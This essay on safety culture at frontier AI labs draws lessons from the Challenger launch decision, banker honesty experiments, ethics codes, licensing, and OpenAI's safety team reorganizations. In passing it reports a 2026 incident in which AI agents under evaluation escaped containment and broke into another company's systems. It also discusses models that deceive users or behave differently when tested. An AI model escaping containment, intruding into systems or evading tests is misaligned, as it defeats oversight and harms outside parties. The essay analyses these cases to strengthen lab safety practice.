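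So the argument about less careful rivals prevailed in one decision and not in the other. One possible reason is that Anthropic's leaders see themselves as running a safe lab at the frontier. Refusing the Pentagon risked money and government business, but Anthropic could go on building leading models. A long pause would have threatened its place at the frontier, which they consider necessary for its mission. Taking part in surveillance is also morally different from failing to stop a race. In any case, the refusal concerned what customers may do with a model, so we can infer little from it about how Anthropic would respond to evidence that the model itself was dangerous.

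### Telling a binding identity from a flattering one

A lab's identity is binding if it makes the lab give up something it wants, and flattering if it only improves the staff's opinion of the lab. To tell which kind a lab has, we need to look for actions that a lab with a flattering identity would be unlikely to take.

Public refusals are weaker evidence of a binding identity than they seem, because they also bring praise. Anthropic's chatbot rose to the top of Apple's app chart within days of the dispute. Suppose a lab is equally likely to have either kind of identity, and that 80% of labs with a binding identity would refuse such a demand, while 40% of the others would refuse for the praise. A refusal would then raise the probability of a binding identity from 50% to 67%.

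A lab would reveal more by holding back a profitable model because of an ambiguous internal warning, while a rival was about to release one and nobody outside knew of the problem. If half the labs with a binding identity would do this and only 5% of those with a flattering identity, seeing it once would raise the probability that a lab's identity is binding from 50% to 91%. These percentages are invented, but the comparison depends on how much less often labs with a flattering identity would hold back the model, not on the exact figures.

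A lab's response to an ambiguous warning shows whether it requires proof of danger or proof of safety. In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. Both labs treated uncertainty as a reason for care, which NASA's managers failed to do. But both still released their products, so the precautions were a much smaller sacrifice than a long delay would have been.

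Outsiders would rarely learn of such a delay, since a lab has little reason to announce that it has a dangerous model it can't yet sell. Independent evaluators working inside the company could see how it made the decision. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to host them even if its rivals do not.

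## Professional identity: researcher, engineer, builder

Conflicts between an employee's professional standards and the employer's interests are rarely recorded in detail. The conflict over launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 was, because the people who decided to launch had to explain their decision in public a few weeks later.

### The management hat

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. The day before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, learned that the temperature in Florida would be about 26°F (−3°C) at lift-off. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to close a gap. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. That evening Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, advised NASA managers by teleconference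 not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any previous flight.

The managers objected. George Hardy said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, complained that under such a rule they might not be able to launch until April. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, again argued against the launch, using a sketch and photographs of soot from an earlier cold flight, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening.

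Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission investigating the accident that Thiokol's senior manager, Jerry Mason, then said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund and three other managers then recommended launching. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

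Lund attributed his two different answers to the same question to a switch in roles. He testified that Thiokol had always had to convince NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't. He did not notice the switch until days later. The Presidential Commission concluded instead that Thiokol's managers had gone against their engineers "to accommodate a major customer". That is close to the more obvious explanation, that Lund's answer changed because he answered the second time as a manager.

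The engineers' view of their own job mattered too. Boisjoly testified that he would never deny managers the right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide. An engineer who thinks this way believes he has done his duty once he has given honest advice, even if he expects a disaster. When the teleconference resumed and a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

### How careful engineers got used to damage

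Diane Vaughan, who introduced the idea of the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), began studying the accident because she thought NASA's managers had broken safety rules. According to *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996), she was about halfway through a year of reading testimony when she realized that the actions she had mistaken for violations were consistent with NASA's rules.

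Vaughan (1997) argues in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* that the crucial decision about *Challenger* came years before the launch. Engineers expected no damage to the O-rings, found some after a flight, and judged it acceptable because their analysis showed that a second ring would hold if the first failed. They based their next judgment on that one. Sometimes several flights without damage followed one with damage, which suggested that they had fixed the problem. A cold launch in January 1985 caused the worst damage so far, but they thought such weather unlikely to recur. By the middle of that year the rings were eroding on every flight, and the engineers took this as a sign that the joint was behaving as they had predicted. The people who opposed launching *Challenger* had recommended those earlier flights.

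A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Space shuttles had flown 24 missions without disaster before *Challenger* was lost. If every flight had carried a 3% chance of losing the shuttle, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 48%. Even at 10% per flight, it would have been 8%.

Professional standards then made the last warning easy to dismiss. Vaughan explains that NASA's engineers respected hunches in the laboratory, but a launch recommendation had to rest on numbers. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could not. Thiokol's charts set a minimum launch temperature of 53°F, but they also included tests suggesting that the rings would seal at 30°F and a flight that had leaked soot at 75°F. All but two of the engineers agreed that the analysis was flawed. The managers attacked it as they would have any weak analysis, and they were not simply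 determined to fly. During Thiokol's private discussion, the senior decision-maker at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center was listing the people he would have to call to cancel the launch. Vaughan concludes that conformity, not deviance, led to the disaster.

The two accounts conflict on some points. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching, whereas Vaughan found that some were in favour but that the investigators called only opponents to testify. Both may be right, since Boisjoly also said that some colleagues later expressed support for the decision. Vaughan's account doesn't excuse everybody. She describes angry managers intimidating the engineers, and the four senior officials the commission asked all said they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

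Each account suggests a different remedy. If managers overruled the engineers' professional judgment, giving engineers a veto should help. If the warning failed the profession's own standards of evidence, a veto would help less, because conscientious engineers would hesitate to use it without data. Lund's testimony about trying to prove the motor would fail fits Vaughan's account better, although Thiokol's managers changed their minds and its engineers did not.

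### What each occupation expects as proof

The technical staff of an AI lab can see themselves as scientists, engineers or builders of a company, and many act as all three in a single day. A scientist's duties are to report results honestly, including unwelcome ones, and to claim no more than the evidence supports. An engineer's first duty is to the people who might get hurt, and the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States requires members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Company builders have obligations to customers, investors and colleagues who have staked their careers on the product, and they expect to learn by releasing it.

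Job titles at the labs blur these roles. "Member of technical staff" covers both researchers and engineers. In July 2025 Elon Musk announced that xAI would drop the word "researcher", which he called a relic of academia, and have only engineers. But these engineers write software, and software engineers have mostly learned their trade on products they can fix after release, so calling them engineers does not give them the habits of people who design bridges.

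A scientist's caution about making claims can be dangerous when the claim is a warning. Suppose a lab gives a model 100 tasks to see whether it deceives its users. A model safe enough to release would deceive them in 1% of tasks, and a dangerous one in 3%. By the usual scientific convention, a researcher reports a problem only if a safe model would get a result this bad less than 5% of the time, which here means at least four deceptions. The dangerous model would deceive users fewer than four times, and so go unreported, 65% of the time. An engineer who wants proof of safety to the same standard would pass the model only if it never deceived users in the test. That rule would reject the dangerous model 95% of the time, but it would also reject the safe one 63% of the time.

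More testing would reduce both errors, if the lab had time for it. Without more testing, staff who see themselves purely as scientists may let a dangerous model through even if no one is careless or dishonest. Staff who see themselves as builders may also prefer the scientist's rule, but because the engineer's rule would often delay a good product.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that frontier labs are already drifting as NASA did. It points to competitive pressure, false reassurance from earlier releases, internal divisions that keep warnings from decision-makers, and oversight that depends on the companies themselves. It also cites a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their containment and broke into another company's systems. By Vaughan's account, the decision people make after the first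 such surprise matters most. If they call it an acceptable side effect of testing capable models, the next incident will need to be worse to alarm them.

Barkett and colleagues argue by analogy with *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and Boeing's 737 MAX. They acknowledge that these cases show how such drift works, not how often it ends in failure. They also overgeneralize when they claim that the burden of proof at the labs has shifted to those who urge caution. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI added protections to models they could not show to be dangerous. The paper's best recommendation is to treat earlier releases as precedent, not proof. *Challenger*'s engineers at least drew conclusions from flights with the same kind of joint, whereas each new AI model can do things its predecessors could not.

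### Reminding bankers of their job

Vaughan's account suggests that occupational norms influence people who are trying to do well. Economists have run experiments on bankers to test whether such norms can also make people behave badly. The best known is Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal's *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014). It starts from the theory that people have several identities, each with its own norms, and follow the norms of whichever identity is most on their minds.

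The researchers recruited 128 employees of a large international bank, who had worked in banking for an average of 11.5 years. Half, chosen at random, answered seven questions about their job, such as which bank employed them, while the others answered questions about things like how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. They knew before each toss whether heads or tails would win about $20, so they could earn up to $200 by lying. To imitate competition in banking, the researchers paid participants only if they did at least as well as a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial.

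Nobody could tell whether an individual had cheated, but an honest group should win about half its coin tosses. The bankers who had answered questions about television reported winning 51.6%, which is consistent with honesty. Those who had just been thinking about their job reported 58.2%. If the second group lied only to their own advantage, they misreported about 16% of their losing tosses, and Cohn and colleagues estimate that 26% of them cheated.

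The same method had no significant effect on 133 employees of other industries, or on 222 students whom the researchers asked about banks. Bankers who had thought about their job did not expect other bankers to cheat more, but they agreed more strongly that social status depends mainly on financial success, and people who agreed more strongly also reported more wins. Because the researchers assigned the questions at random, the result can't be due to banks attracting dishonest people, the explanation that the study of Frankfurt students supported.

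This result has not held up well elsewhere. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, used the same task with 1,282 people on three continents, including 148 bankers in the Middle East and 620 in the Asia-Pacific region. They found some dishonesty, but reminding bankers of their work did not significantly increase it.

One explanation for the failure is which banks agreed to take part, and this matters for anyone hoping to study AI labs. Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, many of which worried about what the study might find. Fourteen were investment banks, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Banks that were confident of their culture were presumably more willing, as Cohn and colleagues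 pointed out in their reply. They added that a third of the participants had heard of the original experiment, and that employees of ordinary commercial banks may differ from people who work in trading or investment banking.

These are fair objections, but the original result is still doubtful. Collins (2022) points out in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us* that, in the comparison groups, employees of other industries reported winning 59.8% of their tosses when they had not been thinking about work, and students reported 57.9%. So the bankers who supposedly turned dishonest acted much like everyone else, and the unusual group was the honest bankers who had answered questions about television. Collins thinks the whole pattern is probably noise, which is quite possible with only 61 and 67 people in the two groups of bankers.

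Collins thinks the failure of such experiments provides almost no evidence about whether a workplace changes people. A few questions on a screen are trivial compared with months among colleagues. Any effect on lab employees probably comes from daily contact with people who call themselves builders or scientists, and a ten-minute experiment would be a poor way to find it.

### Codes and oaths

Professions try to strengthen good norms by writing them down. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computing professionals, updated its code of ethics in 2018 for the first time since 1992. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports a study in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers read eleven short stories about ethical problems at work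 and said what they would do. The answers of participants who first read the code and were told to consider it did not differ significantly from the others'.

Murphy-Hill supports having a code of ethics, but said the team was "unable to find any effect", according to NC State (2018). The study may have been too small to detect a small effect, and it asked participants about imaginary situations. In the phone-call experiment by Burbano and Chiles, workers who signed an honour code misreported fewer of their calls. Signing a promise about the task at hand is probably more effective than reading general principles, especially for people who already think of themselves as ethical.

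News of a real scandal may also influence engineers more than a code of ethics does. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarizes software research, highlights a side finding of the ACM study. Participants who had heard of a real scandal were less likely to say they would do the same thing. The sample was very small, and people who follow such news may care more about ethics to begin with. But an engineer can learn from a scandal what could go wrong, which a rule like "avoid harm" doesn't specify.

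Cohn and colleagues proposed that bankers take a professional oath, as doctors do. The Netherlands has required all bank employees to take one since 2015. They promise to act with integrity and weigh the interests of customers, shareholders, staff and society. A disciplinary body can fine employees who break the rules or temporarily ban them from banking. The ACM has no comparable power. It can expel members, but people don't need to be members to write software or train a model.

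A lab could already ask its staff to swear an oath. The oath would be most useful if it named a specific act, such as refusing to sign a safety report that leaves out a known failure, and if someone other than the lab decided whether an employee had broken it. An oath to benefit humanity would add little, because almost everyone at a frontier lab already believes they are doing that.

### A field without a licensed profession

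*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), by the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, makes the best-known case that codes alone will not work for AI. By then, dozens of companies and governments had published AI principles resembling those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that medical principles work because of the supports around them, and that AI development lacks four of these supports.

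Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the patient's interests before their own. AI developers work mostly for companies that have duties to shareholders, and they may never meet the people their systems affect. Medicine also has a long history from which doctors learn what a good doctor does, and tested ways of turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and rules on consent. Doctors are also legally and professionally accountable, so one who betrays a patient can lose the licence to practise.

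The contrast with medicine has clear exceptions. Doctors work for profit-making hospitals too, and licensing boards have often been slow to discipline them. Medicine also lacked most of these protections for much of its history, so a young field without them may still acquire them. Engineering gained some of them after disasters. Texas began licensing engineers in 1937, months after a gas explosion at a school in New London killed about 300 people, most of them children. Waiting for an accident to prompt such protections would be a poor plan when the risk is catastrophic.

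Mittelstadt himself suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI. The main benefit might be to make a professional's refusal harder to get around. When a building needs a licensed engineer's signature, a client whose engineer refuses to sign must find another who is willing to risk their career. A lab, by contrast, can give a release decision to almost anyone if its evaluator objects. A licence also gives its holder a duty that the employer did not create and cannot cancel, which might have helped Lund when Mason asked him to think as a manager instead of an engineer.

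But licensing has failed to take hold in software before. An American exam for professional software engineers started in 2013, and its organizers dropped it in 2019 after only 81 candidates. AI also lacks proven methods, a difficulty Mittelstadt identifies. A bridge engineer can check a design against an agreed safety margin, but no equivalent exists for a model that might behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Until there is one, an examiner could ask candidates what questions they would raise and what evidence they would accept, but could not check whether they had reached the right answer. The few people able to set the exam would mostly come from the labs.

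Shared aims may also depend less on licensing than Mittelstadt's comparison suggests. Staff at competing labs agree that AI should not kill everyone, which is a stronger common interest than many professions have. They disagree about how likely that is and what would prevent it, so they cannot yet work out from the shared aim what to do on a given day. Nuclear plant operators, by contrast, agree on what counts as an accident and have detailed rules for avoiding one.

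### What people in different AI jobs believe

Beliefs about catastrophic risk seem to vary with occupation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
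| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers differed from the other groups on the first two statements, while academics and industry staff gave similar answers on nearly everything. Industry staff disagreed most strongly that safety work wastes time, so their doubts about catastrophe don't seem to come from hostility to safety. The groups may have different ideas of what safety work is. To an engineer, it could mean making a product reliable, which few people would oppose.

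About 10% of the 1,090 people whom Field emailed took part, and the published figures imply only 14 respondents from industry and seven or eight safety researchers. With so few people, the gap of 0.3 between academics and industry on the first statement could easily be chance. The gap of 2 between industry and the safety researchers is too large for that, but most of the safety researchers came from the AI safety fellowship that funded the survey, so their concern is unsurprising. The industry group was also not a sample of frontier labs.

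77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These views are consistent, since a risk can be both serious and exaggerated, but they are difficult to act on together. An employer who asked only the first question would overestimate how seriously its staff take these risks.

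Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Sixty-three percent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, only 15% thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

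Field found a correlation of only 0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the idea that risks are overstated, so this knowledge accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Learning about the concept may have changed some minds, but worried people also read more about what worries them. Field also gave respondents a short passage, usually a warning about advanced technology, and it barely changed their views. Assigned reading is unlikely to be enough to persuade a lab's engineers to take catastrophic risk seriously.

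### Seeing a risk without the power to act

Engineers who recognize a danger may be unable to act on it. *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (University of Manchester, 2026) describes interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organizations. The engineers readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions. Many could also describe safeguards they wanted but felt unable to introduce because of deadlines, box-ticking and rewards for speed. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The lead researcher, Alessia Vlasceanu, said that raising concerns harmed engineers professionally in these workplaces, and that training individual engineers harder would not solve the problem.

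This is compatible with Field's finding that many experts don't know the basic ideas of AI safety, because the two studies concern different risks. An engineer can notice that a system treats loan applicants unfairly without having thought about whether a future model might resist being turned off. Training could still help with the less familiar risk, even if it does little for the familiar ones.

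Interviews are also weak evidence here because someone who built a system with known faults will find it more comfortable to say "I knew, but I had no power" than "I didn't think about it" or "I wanted the bonus". The researchers plan a larger survey, which could show how common the problem is but would share this weakness. Better evidence would be records of what engineers asked for at the time and what their managers replied, like those the *Challenger* investigators had.

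Those records also suggest that authority is not enough. Lund, the head of engineering, had advised against launching, and one of the NASA managers had said he would not overrule Thiokol. Lund had the power that the Manchester engineers lacked, but he gave way after about half an hour because he could not prove that the rocket would fail.

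## Safety staff as a separate group

Lund had to judge whether the rocket was safe while also speaking for a company that wanted to keep its customer. A lab can spare its managers some of that conflict by employing separate safety staff. But other employees may then treat danger as the safety staff's problem, and a company can ignore one small team more easily than it can ignore all its engineers. The evidence on how this works at AI companies comes from interviews, court testimony and journalism, and the best quantitative evidence comes from banks.

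### How safety work wins support

Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in Elon Musk's court case against the company that about 200 people there work on safety (*About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*). He said one group runs tests and builds guardrails, another trains models to follow human values, and a third writes the rules for how models should behave. The Preparedness team deals with catastrophic risk, and other teams carry out investigations. OpenAI already had more than 3,000 employees in 2025, so its safety staff are at most about 7% of its workforce.

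Safety work at a frontier lab includes two different jobs. In late 2025, MATS Research, which trains newcomers to the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described researchers who try out new ideas and engineers who build those ideas into products. An engineer might have to make a model refuse dangerous requests more often without making it worse at writing code or getting facts right. Labs mostly fill the engineering jobs with people they already employ, while outsiders who have trained in AI safety have a better chance of a research job. So the people who joined because they fear AI may have less influence on the product than colleagues who joined for other reasons.

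Vojta Kovařík suggests in *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* that a company could undermine its safety work without anyone planning to, by giving each team resources in proportion to how much the team helps profits. In a reply that partly fits this account, the OpenAI employee leogao wrote that OpenAI promotes people for work that is obviously useful to it, so research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) gets "a huge boost" if it also improves the models or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current product. A researcher who can explain why a chatbot flatters its users will therefore find support more easily than one who studies whether some future model might hide its aims. leogao thinks this probably explains why so much work described as alignment concerns the current model.

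This can happen without any hostility to safety. According to leogao, abstract research on making models more capable suffers too, and we are lucky that industry funds any of it. But the rule is worse for research on catastrophic risk, because a team that prevents a catastrophe has no visible result to point to, such as the drop in complaints when a chatbot stops insulting customers.

Researchers also gain standing by publishing. A former OpenAI employee quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* said that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers there, and that most of their comments concerned appearances. He said this influenced which projects people took on, because they didn't want to spend months on a paper the company might block. A former researcher said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than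 claims about its downsides. These accounts are anonymous and come from people who have left, but the incentive they describe is plausible at any company that sells what its researchers study.

### "Technical enough"

Even a careful safety team can also miss dangers if other engineers withhold information from it. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people about hazard analysis, which means working out in advance how a system could fail and whom it could hurt. One systems engineer complained that other engineers might not share all the details with a safety team because they did not consider the systems engineers "technical enough".

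A consultant told the researchers that some organizations analyse hazards mainly to placate newer recruits, not as a lasting way to manage risk. If that happens at AI labs, hiring people who worry about safety could lead labs to write more safety documents without changing any decisions, and the documents might reassure the recruits who asked for them.

Each remark came from one person, and the interviewees worked in places such as a self-driving car company, a software company and a think tank, so the study cannot show how common either problem is at frontier labs. People also seemed reluctant to discuss the subject. Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people, mostly through personal connections, and two participants asked to see the questions first so they could get approval to answer. One reason for such caution, suggested in the interviews, is that a company may be easier to blame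 for a hazard if it has looked for it.

One participant had worked for a company that paid employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about later occurred. Such a bonus gives employees a reason to speak up, but they get nothing if their warning leads the company to fix the fault.

### Risk managers in the financial crisis

Before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, bank traders earned bonuses for taking risks that usually paid off, and risk managers had the job of restraining them. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether banks did better in the crisis if their risk managers had more standing. They studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the assets in the country's banking system, and scored each on six features:

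- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

The researchers combined the six into one index using principal component analysis, a statistical technique, so they did not have to decide how much each should count. Their main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

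Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had 10.6% less tail risk during it. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. Ellul and Yerramilli also used data from 1995 to 2010 to compare each bank with itself in other years. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk was 13.2% lower the following year. The average bank's shares fell by 4.7% on its worst days, and a 13.2% reduction would bring that to about 4.1%.

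Comparing each bank with itself rules out the explanation that some banks are always more cautious than others. But a bank that becomes more cautious might promote its risk officer and take fewer risks at the same time, without the promotion being the cause. Ellul and Yerramilli think that promotions and changes in caution both affect risk-taking and that the two effects are very hard to separate, though their further tests suggest that changes in caution do not explain the whole result. Banks with higher scores also seemed at first to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis better accounted for bank size.

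The results are evidence against the rival theory that banks generally appoint risk managers to satisfy regulators and give them no real power, though some banks may do so. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, but in 2009 fewer than half had one among their five highest-paid executives. Having the post therefore no longer distinguished one bank from another, but its rank still did. Outsiders who want to know how seriously a lab takes safety should likewise ask where its head of safety ranks, as well as whether it has one.

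Banks also seem to learn slowly. Those that did worst in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk controls in later years than other banks, and did not strengthen them any faster.

A safety officer at an AI lab probably has a harder job than a risk officer of the same rank at a bank. A bank's shareholders bear much of the loss when its bets go wrong, so a good risk officer saves them money. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares in the lab.

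### OpenAI's dissolved teams

OpenAI has repeatedly created specialist safety teams and later moved their work elsewhere. After its head of trust and safety stepped down in 2023, the company replaced his division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems would work on releasing models safely, Superalignment on controlling AI smarter than people, and Preparedness on assessing the dangers of new models.

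OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured at the time. The team never received that share, according to a *Fortune* report cited by the newsletter Obsolete. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, the month its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and said it was integrating the work more deeply into the rest of its research. That October it also disbanded a team that advised on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* later reported that the company had broken up another team, a group of seven that promoted its mission.

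Preparedness lasted longer. One of its supporters at OpenAI, leopold, asked for applicants who "really get AGI risk" in *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is popular with people who worry about AI. A commenter asked what would happen if the team concluded that OpenAI should stop its AGI research, and whether any senior manager would listen.

The team's first head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, moved to other research in July 2024. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Mądry had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the later head of recruiting who praised "doers", succeeded him. By April 2025 Candela had left the post to become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI said then that several teams shared the preparedness work and a Safety Advisory Group of its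 own staff oversaw it. It said the group's leaders would serve one-year terms to balance continuity with fresh perspectives.

*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president in July 2026, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. In August the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the break-in by OpenAI's escaped AI agents. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and then added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improving AI, all reporting to its new head of safety, Saachi Jain, but the *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story.

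Both sides say that senior people in different areas now own different risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before it sells shares to the public. A better argument is that safety researchers who work beside the people building a model will learn about problems sooner and can fix them with less work. Kolter testified that other teams were doing some of the research of the dissolved Superalignment and AGI readiness teams, though it is unclear from his testimony how much of it has stopped.

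Constantin objects that no single team now sees all the risks together. Suppose three people each oversee one kind of danger and may approve a model if its risk of causing that kind of catastrophe is below 3%. If each finds a risk of 2%, all three will approve the model. But if the dangers are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is nearly 6%. Jain could notice this, since all three leaders report to her, but that would help much less if she can't hold back a release.

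Repeated reorganization also makes people lose track of who is responsible. A former employee told Obsolete that even people inside OpenAI couldn't tell what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept the promise, and who was working on it. This confusion seems more serious than the loss of any particular team.

### A small recruiting pool

Advertising a safety job on the Effective Altruism Forum is an efficient way to find people who already care about catastrophic risk, but it reaches a narrow group. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of that group, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, decides to work on the dangers of AI and gets a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings, the student reads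 safety research on the same forums that prompted the career choice. They say real people follow roughly this path.

"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" examines four of the AI safety community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. It argues that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. If so, a lab that hires several safety researchers may get less independent judgment than it expects, because the researchers learned what to worry about from the same places.

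Money and friendship also connect the community. Transformer reports that one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, and that researchers in the San Francisco area often have friends, former colleagues or partners at the labs. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so this criticism comes from inside the community.) The employers whom MATS Research interviewed trusted a recommendation from a respected colleague more than credentials, interviews or publications. They had too few senior people to supervise beginners and could not risk mistakes. Relying on recommendations is sensible for each employer, but it keeps the community small by making it hard for people without connections to get in.

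A group like this might come to see danger too readily. Transformer quotes a paper that compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI system pursues hidden aims, with research fifty years ago on whether apes could learn language, when researchers read too much into what they saw. Outside checks would help but seem to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Navaie was the only person who assessed the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations, so they were not obviously overconfident.

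People in AI safety do not all think alike, and the charge of monoculture also goes too far if it implies that they do. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found more opposition than the interviewer had expected to the field's standard views, including the view that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals. But people who disagree about strategy can still lack the same experience. For instance, they may all know the theory of how an AI could deceive its makers without any of them ever having had to shut down a factory.

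There is a good case for shared commitment among safety staff. According to one AI professor quoted by Transformer, most academics until recently dismissed safety research as "very fringe", so much less of it would exist without a committed community. People who trust each other can also share findings quickly, and a researcher with an unwelcome test result is probably more likely to persist if a nearby colleague takes it seriously.

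The same closeness can make other people stop listening. The researcher Naomi Saphra compared academics' old suspicion of the field to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Some engineers at the labs may feel the same. leogao attributes much of the antipathy towards safety to a wider dislike of "safetyism" in society. A warning from someone with a different background might be harder to dismiss, which is a practical reason for labs to hire some safety staff from outside the community.

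### A team with authority, or a duty for everyone

Making safety everyone's job avoids creating a separate group that others distrust, but employees may not share the responsibility in practice. One of the people Martelaro and colleagues interviewed first said that all employees shared responsibility for safety, then mentioned that the team usually left its designer out of discussions of hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title".

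A separate team can weaken everyone else's sense of duty. Suppose ten engineers see signs of a flaw and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 89%. If they assume the safety team will catch such flaws, and each engineer's chance of reporting it drops to 5%, the chance of at least one report falls to 40%. The safety team would then have to find 82% of such flaws by itself to make up the difference. It is unlikely to do that if the engineers also keep details from it.

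But reports are useless if nobody can act on them. According to leogao, teams stop talking to one another by default as companies grow, and even when they do talk, changing what they do often takes a lot of work from higher up. That favours a specialist team with a senior leader who can delay a release. The bank study suggests the same, though it is one study of a different industry. The rest of the staff should still have to report what they see, and a product team should not be able to decide alone what the specialists need to know.

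The safety leader's position in the organization matters as much as the size of the team. A head of safety who reports to the head of research has to persuade someone whose success depends on better models. An executive in charge of both safety and research, as under OpenAI's merger of July 2026, has to weigh one against the other, much as Lund did. Direct access to a board committee would reduce this conflict if the committee's members understand the subject and meet often. Lund's case suggests that the safety leader would also need permission to delay a release when test results are merely unclear.

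## Leaving, speaking up and staying silent

An employee who thinks a lab is taking too much risk can argue, resign, or keep working and say nothing. Most of what outsiders know about these choices comes from people who left and from companies defending themselves, and people who kept quiet rarely explain why.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organization can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave, so they are more likely to complain first. But managers take a complaint more seriously if the person making it might leave.

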